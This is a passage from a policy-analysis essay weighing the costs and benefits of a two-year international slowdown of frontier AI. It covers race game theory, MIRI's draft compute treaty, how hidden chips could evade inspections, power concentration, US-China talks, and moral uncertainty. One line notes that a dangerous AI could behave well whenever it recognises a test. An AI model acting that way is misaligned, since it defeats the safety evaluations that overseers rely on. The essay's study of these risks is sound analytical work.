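Suppose the slowdown in the test case postpones only a quarter of the benefit assumed in the earlier calculations, because the rest comes from existing models or has to wait for trials and clinics that frontier AI would not have sped up. The quarter, like the test case, is an illustration, not an estimate. In the inequality from the first section, the cost of delay, D, falls to a quarter of its earlier value. The value at stake, V, stays the same because a catastrophe would still kill everyone. If coordination costs nothing and a failed agreement does no extra harm, the break-even risk reduction also falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

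| Assumptions | Break-even, all delayed | Break-even, a quarter delayed | Chance of holding needed, a quarter delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, present death rate | 1.1 points | 0.3 points | 6% |
| People now alive, 2.5% death rate | 4.0 points | 1.0 points | 20% |
| People now alive, present death rate, 3% discount, life ten times as good | 5.6 points | 1.4 points | 28% |
| Jones's first rule, average American | 3.3 points | 0.8 points | 17% |
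| Jones's first model, half the American average | 5.8 points | 1.5 points | 29% |

The slowdown reduces risk by five points, which changes the result in two of these rows from net harm to net benefit. People who discount the future and expect a far better life after the launch would now gain from waiting, and so would the poorer person in Jones's first model. In the other rows, a slowdown that was certain to hold already did more good than harm, and now a much less reliable agreement would be enough. The total view's threshold was already so low that dividing it by four makes no practical difference.

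Partial aggregation also becomes more favourable to the slowdown, because the expected deaths from delay fall from 99 million to about 25 million, compared with the 400 million expected deaths that the slowdown prevents. Strict contractualism does not add up deaths, so a smaller toll changes its conclusion only if each dying patient's own chance of a timely cure is also lower.

The column in which the whole benefit is delayed is the right one for people who expect AI to end ageing. Those who expect much less from AI have little reason to oppose the slowdown, even if every benefit has to wait. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even in the second row would fall from 4.0 points to 0.7, because those who died waiting would miss 20 extra years instead of more than a thousand.

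## What coordination costs and how it can fail

On most of the assumptions so far, the slowdown in the test case does more good than harm if the agreement holds. But rival companies and governments would have to make and keep that agreement, and each could gain a lead by cheating. These difficulties affect three terms in the inequality from the first section, which are the chance that coordination holds (s), its direct cost (C) and the extra harm if it fails (H).

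### When each side would slow down if the other did

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks this may be too pessimistic. He imagines that your country and a rival could each rush to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and otherwise your country shapes the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the world. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10% and neither side dominates.

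If one side expects its rival to rush, it should rush too, because reaching advanced AI first lowers the risk of extinction and leaves it better off if humanity survives. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing raises that risk from 10% to 50%, and dominating the world afterwards may not be worth it. If it isn't, each side wants to slow down as long as it expects the other to, which makes the race a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang also make this comparison.

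Which game the two countries are playing depends on how bad each would find a world shaped by the other. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you, a world shaped by your country is worth 1, and a world shaped by the rival is worth v. A world that neither dominates is worth the average of 1 and v, and if both countries rush, each has an even chance of winning. Carlsmith's risks then give these values:

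| v | Both slow | Only you rush | Only the rival rushes | Both rush | How sure you must be that the rival will slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | You should rush anyway |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 11% |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the others are stag hunts, with the dividing line at v = 0.11. A utilitarian who thought people would fare equally well whichever country won would be in the last row and need very little trust to slow down. Governments usually care more about who wins, so they need more trust.

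Trust is much less likely to be enough in the test case than in Carlsmith's example, because slowing down reduces the risk by only five percentage points. Suppose the risk is 20% if either country rushes and 15% if both slow down. If the rival slows down, rushing alone is worth 0.80 to you, and joining the slowdown is worth more only if v is above 0.88. For almost any pair of rivals, then, the test case is a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but each would be tempted to break the agreement even if it were sure the other would keep it, so they would need inspections and penalties as well as trust.

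Carlsmith notes that the real situation could be better or worse than either game. If two rushed projects are more dangerous than one, a country might do best to go slowly even while its rival rushes. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush no matter what others do and won't want an agreement. He also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a country that assumes its rival will cheat has a reason to cheat first.

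### How careful a leader can afford to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI with no agreement between them. Each team chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that number is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team's speed is its skill minus its care, and the fastest team wins. The model also includes the teams' enmity towards one another, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

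Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and both teams know that the leader's skill is 0.3 higher. If the leader chose a care of 0.5, the other team could win with a care just below 0.2. That team would accept an 80% chance of disaster, since losing is as bad for it as a disaster. The leader must therefore lower its care to 0.3, so that the other team can't win even by taking no care. The winning AI then causes a disaster 70% of the time. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose a care of 0.6, because the other team would rather see a fairly careful rival win than win recklessly itself. In general, the leader's care is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

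Having more teams can also make a disaster more likely, and *Racing to the Precipice* finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities. A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals only slightly improves its chance of winning by taking a little less care, but if two teams know they are equally capable, either can win by being slightly less careful than the other.

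Inspections meant to build trust might therefore make the race more dangerous if they reveal that two countries are almost level but cannot stop either from cheating. But the model includes no agreements or penalties, so it does not show that inspections are harmful when someone can enforce an agreement.

### What inspectors would have to count

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, has published a detailed draft of an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI under the agreement.

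The draft limits the number of calculations that developers may use to train a new model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is strict enough to prohibit training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

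Inspectors can enforce such limits because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies make these chips or the machines that produce them. Under the draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by following sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the sites, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the monitoring. Carlsmith mentions similar ideas, such as chips that report their location or limit how fast they can communicate.

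Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need roughly two to four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an owner just below the chip limit could hardly complete a prohibited run during a two-year slowdown. But 130 to 260 hidden chips could do it in three months, and they would cost only $4 million to $8 million and fit in an ordinary building. Inspectors could probably find a secret data centre large enough to train a frontier model, but preventing every run above the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit would be much harder.

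Better algorithms weaken the limits further. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader after a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. The test case's slowdown would end just before the first project caught up. But the estimate is uncertain, and if the halving time were five months, the lower end of its range, the first project would catch up after 17 months. A pause might also slow research on algorithms.

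Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, and to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. But a few people with a whiteboard can start work on a new algorithm, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be sure nobody was secretly doing so would be far more frightening than monitoring chips. He also suggests tightening the limits on computing power as algorithms improve. At the estimated rate of improvement, the draft's upper limit would have to fall by a factor of eight over two years just to keep the permitted models from becoming more capable.

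### Money, secrets and lost leads

The direct cost of inspections is probably small compared with what is at stake. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material around the world on a budget of roughly €150 million a year. Suppose AI inspections cost $10 billion a year, or $20 billion over the two years of the test case. If a life is worth $10 million, as in Jones's calculations, $20 billion is equivalent to 2,000 lives, while the slowdown would prevent 400 million expected deaths if it held. Even losing 1% of the world's output for two years, about $2 trillion, would be equivalent to only 200,000 lives, or two million at a tenth of Jones's value. C is therefore unlikely to decide whether a slowdown is worthwhile.

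A company that expects to lose its customers to a rival will count this as a huge loss, but much of it is the rival's gain, so it hardly reduces total welfare. The loss could still prevent an agreement, because those who would lose may have a veto. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal would hurt the AI industry and financial markets and give up America's lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

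Protecting secrets is a harder problem. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that doesn't compete with it. Carlsmith doubts that an international body could do the same, since American officials would assume that its Chinese staff reported to Beijing, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about its American staff. An algorithm leaked by inspectors could help the secret projects that the agreement was meant to prevent. A fixed-length slowdown avoids part of this difficulty, because nobody has to judge whether a particular new model is safe enough to build. Inspectors would mainly need to know how many chips each side was using and for what kind of work.

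Companies that want to slow down by agreement also face antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. To customers, a pact to delay better models looks a lot like a cartel. Governments could grant an exemption, and Amodei has asked for this kind of help. But companies might then use safety meetings to keep prices high or shut out new competitors. A narrow exemption that covered only training limits and required a regulator to attend the meetings would reduce this risk but slow the talks.

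Negotiation also takes time. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the two governments first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023. About a year later, in November 2024, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the agreement included no inspections. Amodei fears that agents could do enormous damage within six to twelve months, so an agreement that takes two years to negotiate may come after the period when it would have helped most.

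### Who controls the brakes

Carlsmith worries most that a slowdown could give too few people too much power. A national regulator worries him less, because it can decide which AI systems are safe without owning any, just as aviation authorities certify planes without building them. Internationally, no neutral authority exists to do this. Governments might therefore merge their AI work into a single project, or one country might use overwhelming military power to stop everyone else. Either could give a small group control over the most advanced AI.

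On the total view, this harm could be as large as the benefit. A permanent world dictatorship could be a catastrophe in the sense used here. Suppose it would be as bad as extinction. If enforcing the slowdown made it five percentage points more likely, that would cancel the test case's five-point gain. If the dictatorship would destroy only half the future's value, it would take a ten-point increase to cancel the gain.

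Supporters of slowing down reply that a race can also concentrate power, because the winner might use AI to dominate everyone else. Extra time could help societies prepare checks on that power. Governments can also write safeguards into the agreement, such as dividing oversight among several bodies, publishing decisions and setting an expiry date. Carlsmith considers these sensible but does not think they settle whether a slowdown would reduce this danger or add to it. The answer depends heavily on the agreement's design. A two-year limit on large training runs, with inspectors from both sides, does not give anyone control of a superintelligence, but a single international project might.

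Penalties create another danger. If a country expels the inspectors, the others may have to choose between letting it race ahead and attacking its data centres. Carlsmith mentions that governments might agree to build data centres where their rivals could easily destroy them, so that each side had less reason to cheat. An attack by one nuclear power on another could start a war that itself threatened humanity's survival, so a utilitarian would have to include that risk in H.

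Less dramatic failures could also make AI more dangerous. Bostrom lists several, including a pause that exempts military work. Developers might then move to secret defence projects, where they would focus more on destructive uses and fewer outsiders could check their work. A pause might also hold only in the countries that take safety seriously and leave frontier development to those that don't. Poorly designed rules might keep companies busy with paperwork that doesn't reduce the real risks. If people call for a pause that never happens and no disaster follows, others may be less willing to listen to them later.

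Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. He thinks the danger of permanent authoritarian rule is large enough to matter even compared with extinction, though he doesn't conclude that democracies should race.

### A pause that never ends

A slowdown could also fail by lasting too long. Critics of a long pause point to Germany, where the government announced a three-month suspension of its plans to extend the life of nuclear power plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The suspension became part of a policy to abandon nuclear power, and the last plants closed in 2023. Something similar can happen without a formal ban if regulators keep adding requirements until hardly anyone can meet them.

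A pause on AI may be especially hard to end. If developers must first prove that a new system is safe, they may never be able to, since a dangerous system could behave well whenever it recognises a test. An overhang would give governments another reason to keep extending the pause, because restarting would become more dangerous the longer they waited.

Bostrom describes how people might keep postponing a launch that they all want to happen eventually. He compares them to someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. Each time a launch date arrives, they think "not today". Even people with consistent preferences could do this as a group. If those in charge are never very old or very sick, each generation of leaders may prefer to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, so he worries about it mainly when one country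 or international body controls the timing.

Even a small chance that a slowdown becomes permanent can cancel its benefit to people now alive. At the present death rate, the test case's slowdown gives each person about 54 more expected years if it holds and ends on time. A permanent ban would take away about 1,080 expected years per person compared with an immediate launch, so a 5% chance of the slowdown becoming permanent would cancel the gain. With Bostrom's higher death rate, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. Both thresholds assume that AI would end ageing, and they would be much higher for someone who expected it to add only a few decades of life.

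A long overrun would do much less harm. If the slowdown continued after two years but the risk stayed at 15%, people now alive would still gain on average unless it lasted more than eight years, again assuming the present death rate. On the total view, even a permanent pause could do more good than harm if the future without advanced AI were good enough.

An end date that governments can change only by making a new agreement would protect against a permanent pause, but it could also let AI development resume when everyone could see that it was still dangerous. Carlsmith suggests reviewing the restrictions at each new level of capability and weighing further delay against its costs, without requiring near-certainty that the next system is safe. This responds better to evidence, but somebody has to make those decisions, which brings back the worry about power.

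### What past restraint had in its favour

Supporters of slowing down point out that people have held back dangerous technologies before. In 1974, biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them under safety rules after the Asilomar conference the following year. In 2014, the United States stopped funding research that could make certain viruses more dangerous, then lifted the suspension three years later. These cases show that a pause can end. Many countries also ban human cloning and show no sign of lifting the bans soon.

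None of these bans made a country give up much wealth or military power, though. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing them. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed, but in 1963 the three countries agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from far away, but underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, so the treaty allowed them. An AI agreement might have to make a similar compromise, limiting large data centres but not research on algorithms.

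Biological weapons show what can happen when an agreement bans more than anyone can check. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, then ran a huge secret programme at many sites for years. The convention had no effective system of inspections. By contrast, inspectors have supervised the destruction of all chemical weapons stocks declared under a later treaty, although Syria's government continued to use such weapons after joining.

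AI companies have much more money at stake than the biologists of 1974 had, and governments may expect AI to give them a decisive military advantage. But Carlsmith thinks people can do very difficult things when they are frightened enough. He cites an estimate that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about six trillion dollars in today's money. The Allies did this to defeat an enemy, so it is weaker evidence that countries can cooperate with one. The nuclear treaties are better precedents for that kind of cooperation, and their most successful parts limited things that each side could see.

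### A leader, a legislature or a treaty

A single company could slow down without this coordination if it was far enough ahead. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart. Even a six-month delay would lower the test case's risk only from 20% to 18.6%, if research reduced the risk at the usual rate. At the present death rate, people now alive would break even if the risk fell by about 0.3 percentage points, so the delay would still be well worth doing, though it would achieve less than a third as much as the full slowdown.

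A company can also drop out of the race and work on safety research that everyone can use. This might help others, but the companies still racing can go on taking the same risks.

National rules would make it easier for every American company to wait, because they remove the pressure from domestic competitors. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such rules, since governments already make companies prove that aircraft and medicines are safe. He argues that a company whose product might kill everyone should have to meet at least as high a standard. If China kept going while American companies waited, however, America could lose its lead in about six months. Export controls might lengthen that lead, but they also make China less willing to negotiate.

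An international agreement could last longest, but it needs the inspections and penalties that the other options avoid. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China took part, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the coalition would have to persuade or force other countries to join. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could use limits on chips to prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but that a pause of several decades would probably fail as algorithms improved.

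If he is right, a treaty could last long enough for the test case. Bostrom suggests a limited version, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. This would require much less surveillance than MIRI's draft and would be less likely to become permanent. It would also catch fewer cheats, but that matters less if the suspension lasts two years rather than twenty. National rules could help make such a treaty possible, because a government can't promise other countries that it will limit training if it has no power to limit what its own companies do.

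### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the United States and China began badly. According to the Los Angeles Times, an American delegation met Chinese officials in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese treated the subject as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was then the US national security adviser, later said that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. This suspicion is a serious obstacle to any agreement based on chips, because the United States already restricts China's access to them.

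Both governments became more interested after Anthropic's Mythos model showed in 2026 how well AI could break into computer systems. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin regular talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites experts who think the two countries might notify each other of accidents but do not expect them to govern AI together. Even to notify each other, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree on which ones to pass on.

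A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the talks as an "important pathway" but asked for something broader, with the United Nations playing a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) also reports that Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted America to stay ahead.

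Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. The Chinese government objected to the restriction. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

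None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump still rejects a slowdown, and the White House accord with six technology companies is voluntary and covers audits and internal controls. The incident channel could still help a later agreement by getting officials on both sides used to exchanging sensitive information. If they reported accidents honestly, each government might also see more evidence that its own AI was dangerous, which could move the two countries from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

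### The test case when the agreement fails

The minimum chance of success the test case's agreement needs depends on what happens if it fails. If failure adds no danger, the worst outcome is that developers lose the full two years and make no progress on safety. The earlier calculations for people now alive assumed this outcome, and the agreement needed a 79% chance of holding at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, or 22% at the present death rate. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's rate is too high and uses 0.75% a year in his own comparison.

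A broken agreement would probably end sooner than that. If it collapsed after six months and everyone went back to full speed, people would lose only about a quarter as much by waiting. If it collapsed on the first day, they would lose nothing, and almost any chance of success would make it worth trying.

This changes if failure makes AI more dangerous. Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless developer's has a 30% chance. If a broken agreement raises the chance that the reckless developer wins from 25% to 75%, it adds five percentage points to the overall risk. On the total view, that harm is as large as the benefit of success, which removes five points, so the agreement needs a better than even chance of holding. More generally, if failure adds δ points and success removes five, the chance must be above δ ÷ (5 + δ).

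The table shows how likely the agreement must be to hold for the slowdown to do more good than harm. As before, the assumptions are that all the benefits of AI are delayed and that a failed agreement brings no progress on safety.

| What failure does | Total view | People now alive, 2.5% death rate | People now alive, present death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes two years | Almost zero | 79% | 22% |
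| Wastes six months | Almost zero | 49% | 7% |
| Ends at once, adds 1 point of risk | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Ends at once, adds 5 points | 50% | 83% | 57% |
| Wastes two years, adds 5 points | 50% | 90% | 61% |

On the total view, the length of a failed slowdown hardly matters compared with the danger it leaves behind. People now alive have reason to care about both. In the last two rows, the total view and the person-affecting view at the present death rate give similar answers, although they differ greatly on how much harm delay does.

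Good inspections make cheating less attractive, which raises the chance that the agreement holds. They also reveal a cheat before it has gained much of a lead, which lowers the added risk. If inspections cut the added risk from five points to one, then on the total view the agreement would need only a 17% chance of holding, instead of 50%. A government that can't get its rival to promise two years could start with six months and good inspections, and extend the agreement if both sides keep it.

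## Choosing when both the probabilities and the moral theory are disputed

The test case assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe, but informed people give estimates from 0% to 100%. They also disagree about which moral theory to apply. A government could therefore accept every calculation so far and still not know whether to slow AI down.

### How far the estimates differ

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, one of the largest surveys. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance, with no deadline, that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, and that the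 middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

People also quote 10% as the researchers' median. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was 10% for one wording and 5% for the other three. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey with a median of 10%, in which a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

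Newer surveys ask about different outcomes. In May and June 2026, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. People might recover from that, so it is less severe than a catastrophe as defined here, but the question also leaves out a takeover that spares most people. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet put its own question to 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. At Harvard, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the 2023 question to the audience of a public event.

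| Who answered | Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI researchers, October 2026 | A catastrophe caused by AI this century | More than four in ten said at least 10% |
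| Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some said nobody knows enough to estimate it |
| Harvard event audience | Same as 2023, but with AI "unimpeded" | Median between 40% and 60% |

The Harvard audience was probably more worried than most people, since its members had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. The word "unimpeded" may also matter. The original risk in the first section's inequality is the risk without a slowdown, but someone who gives a low estimate may be expecting governments to step in, as one of Hanania's readers points out. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found that some of its forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

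The definition of "catastrophe" also needs checking. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of turning catastrophic within five years, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

AI models' answers vary much less than researchers' do. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. This is weak evidence about the real risk, since the models probably learned from published surveys.

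None of these surveys measured how much a two-year slowdown would reduce the risk. The test case assumes a reduction of a quarter. If that proportion held at any starting level, and the death rate stayed at its present level, the slowdown would benefit people now alive as long as the starting risk was above about 5.3%. The median researcher's estimate in 2023 was just below that, and the mean was three times as high. Someone who finds every researcher equally credible should use the mean, because expected value depends on the average probability. On the total view, even a starting risk of 0.1% would be far more than enough for the slowdown to do more good than harm.

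Carlsmith gets a similar result by a rougher method. He assumes that 0.75% of people die each year and that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe. Depending on whether the deaths or the other existential risks matter more, delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and one percentage point a year. He thinks this would be quite easy for at least a few years. But he criticises supporters of slowing who treat any risk, even 1%, as a sufficient reason to wait without asking how fast waiting would reduce it.

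### Tiny chances of an enormous future

The test case exceeds the total view's break-even point by so much that even an agreement with a one-in-a-million chance of holding would be worth trying, if failure only wasted two years. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. A fanatic thinks that however much good you could do for certain, a tiny chance of some much larger good is better.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended this view. Suppose you could save a thousand lives for certain. A 99% chance of saving a million seems better, and reducing that chance by a further 1% of its value to save a billion seems better still. After about 1,400 such swaps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every swap was an improvement, the last gamble must be better than saving the thousand. Anyone who disagrees has to say that at some point no number of extra lives can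 make up for a slightly lower chance, or that a series of improvements can leave you worse off.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to let irrelevant facts affect their choices, such as how well people lived in some ancient civilisation. Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies that the general principle behind this argument conflicts with fanaticism. A restricted version of the principle can still support fanaticism, but Russell thinks all the consistent positions are very strange.

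Some critics would ignore very small chances. Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, suggested ignoring those below one in 10,000. But then the answer depends on how you divide up the choice. The test case's slowdown cuts the risk by five points over 730 days, which is about one in 14,600 per day. Someone who used Buffon's limit would accept the slowdown as a whole but refuse each day of it if the days were judged separately. Other critics put a ceiling on how much total value the future can have. A total utilitarian can't easily accept this, since total utilitarianism counts every happy life equally.

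The test case does not depend on fanaticism, though. Even if the agreement had only a one-in-five chance of holding, it would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people insure their homes against less likely disasters. The objection to fanaticism is much stronger against the claim that the future is so valuable that any chance of success is enough. An opponent could similarly argue that delay has a tiny chance of depriving humanity of an even greater future, and nobody could say which tiny chance was larger.

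### When nobody can foresee the long-run effects

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness about the distant future. In the first, the unknown effects can be ignored. Helping someone across the road slightly changes when other people travel and meet, which could one day lead to the birth of a tyrant, but walking on is just as likely to do so. The second kind, complex cluelessness, is harder to dismiss because there are real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them.

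Slowing frontier AI might give researchers time to prevent extinction, or it might let a careless developer take the lead. Suppose an agreement has a 30% to 70% chance of holding, and that it cuts the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points if it holds but adds between one and ten if it fails. The slowdown could then remove as much as 3.2 points of risk or add as much as 5.5. The midpoints give a net increase of 0.25 points, a slight harm on the total view, but a small change in either estimate would reverse it.

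Some philosophers say people should act on their best guess anyway. Others think either choice is permissible when the range includes both good and bad results. A government can also change the policy until the right choice no longer depends on the guess. If inspections kept the added risk at one point, the slowdown would reduce risk by between 0.8 and 3.2 points overall, so it would help even at the pessimistic end.

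This problem is smaller for people who count only those now alive, because most of the effects they care about come sooner. But they still have to guess how a failed agreement would change the race.

### When caution favours extinction

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that, on the total view, caution can be a reason to prefer extinction to survival, because a future full of suffering could be worse than no future at all.

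His argument uses Lara Buchak's theory that people may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In one common version, you start with the value of the worst outcome and add each improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. A coin flip for $100 is then worth $25 instead of $50.

Suppose that if humanity avoids catastrophe in the test case, there is a 92% chance of a good future, worth 1, and an 8% chance of a terrible one, worth −10, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.92 − 0.80, or 0.12, so the slowdown does good. Buchak's rule gives −0.697 without the slowdown and −0.702 with it, so under that rule the slowdown does slight harm. The slowdown stops being worthwhile when the chance of a terrible future exceeds 9.1% under expected value and 7.5% under Buchak's rule.

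The reversal is therefore possible, but in this example only for people who already thought survival was barely worthwhile. The example also assumes that developers and governments learn nothing during the slowdown about preventing terrible futures. If two more years cut the chance of such a future from 8% to 7%, the slowdown would be worthwhile again under Buchak's rule. For anyone who thinks extinction is the worst possible outcome, caution strengthens the case for slowing down, because raising the chance of survival from 80% to 85% then counts as a 13% improvement instead of 6%.

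### Choosing between moral theories

Someone unsure whether the total view or a person-affecting view is right could treat that uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each choice, they would multiply the value each theory gives it by their credence in that theory (how likely they think it is to be right), then add the results.

The two theories can disagree about the test case. At the present death rate, people now alive who discount later years at 3% and expect life after a successful launch to be ten times as good would benefit from the slowdown only if it cut the risk by at least 5.6 percentage points. It cuts the risk by five, and for them the 0.6-point shortfall is as bad as 48 million expected deaths. On the total view, the slowdown saves about 5 × 10²⁸ lives if humanity settles the Virgo Supercluster for a billion years. If a life counts equally on both theories, a credence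 in the total view of about one in a billion trillion is then enough to favour the slowdown. Even if humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, a credence of about one in 80,000 is enough.

This is the problem of fanaticism again, with doubtful theories in place of unlikely events. A theory on which even more is at stake could overrule the total view in the same way. Simple weighting also assumes a common unit, and there is no obvious way to convert between the lives that matter on one theory and those that matter on another. One remedy is to rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is equally large on each. If slowing and not slowing are the only options, this method favours whichever has more credence behind it. But it gives equally credible theories the same influence, even if the choice hardly matters on one and matters enormously on the other.

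A simpler rule is to follow your favourite theory, the one you think most likely to be right. This prevents a theory you barely believe from determining your choice. However, the result depends on how finely you divide the theories. Suppose you have 30% credence in the total view and 70% in person-affecting views. If you divide the person-affecting views into four versions at 17.5% each, the total view becomes your favourite, although you think it is probably wrong.

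Bostrom proposed a moral parliament as a compromise. It is an assembly that one person imagines, unlike the citizens' assemblies that Landemore and Tang want. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be correct. The delegates first bargain as though an option with 40% of the votes had a 40% chance of winning, which gives even a majority a reason to make deals. They then vote, and the option with the most votes wins.

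Suppose 30 delegates hold the total view, 50 hold the person-affecting view with the 5.6-point break-even, and 20 are strict contractualists who side with a dying patient. In a plain vote, the slowdown in the test case loses 70 to 30. But the total-view delegates care far more about extinction than about money, so they can offer to pay for faster drug trials and wider medical use of existing AI. If this cut the loss from waiting to a quarter of its size, the person-affecting break-even would fall to 1.4 points, and the slowdown would pass 80 to 20.

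The total view still has a lot of influence in this parliament, but it does not dominate. Its delegates might want to wait for decades if the risk kept falling. With simple weighting they would get their way, but here they would need the votes of people who expect to die during the wait. One weakness of the method is that nobody knows how to choose the number of seats except by intuition. Another is that the terms depend on what happens if the talks fail. If failure means the race continues, the delegates who oppose a slowdown can hold out for a better deal.

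### Which mistakes people can correct

Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. It exists only if you might learn something that would change your decision. A slowdown has option value for humanity as a whole, since people can lift it but can't reverse extinction.

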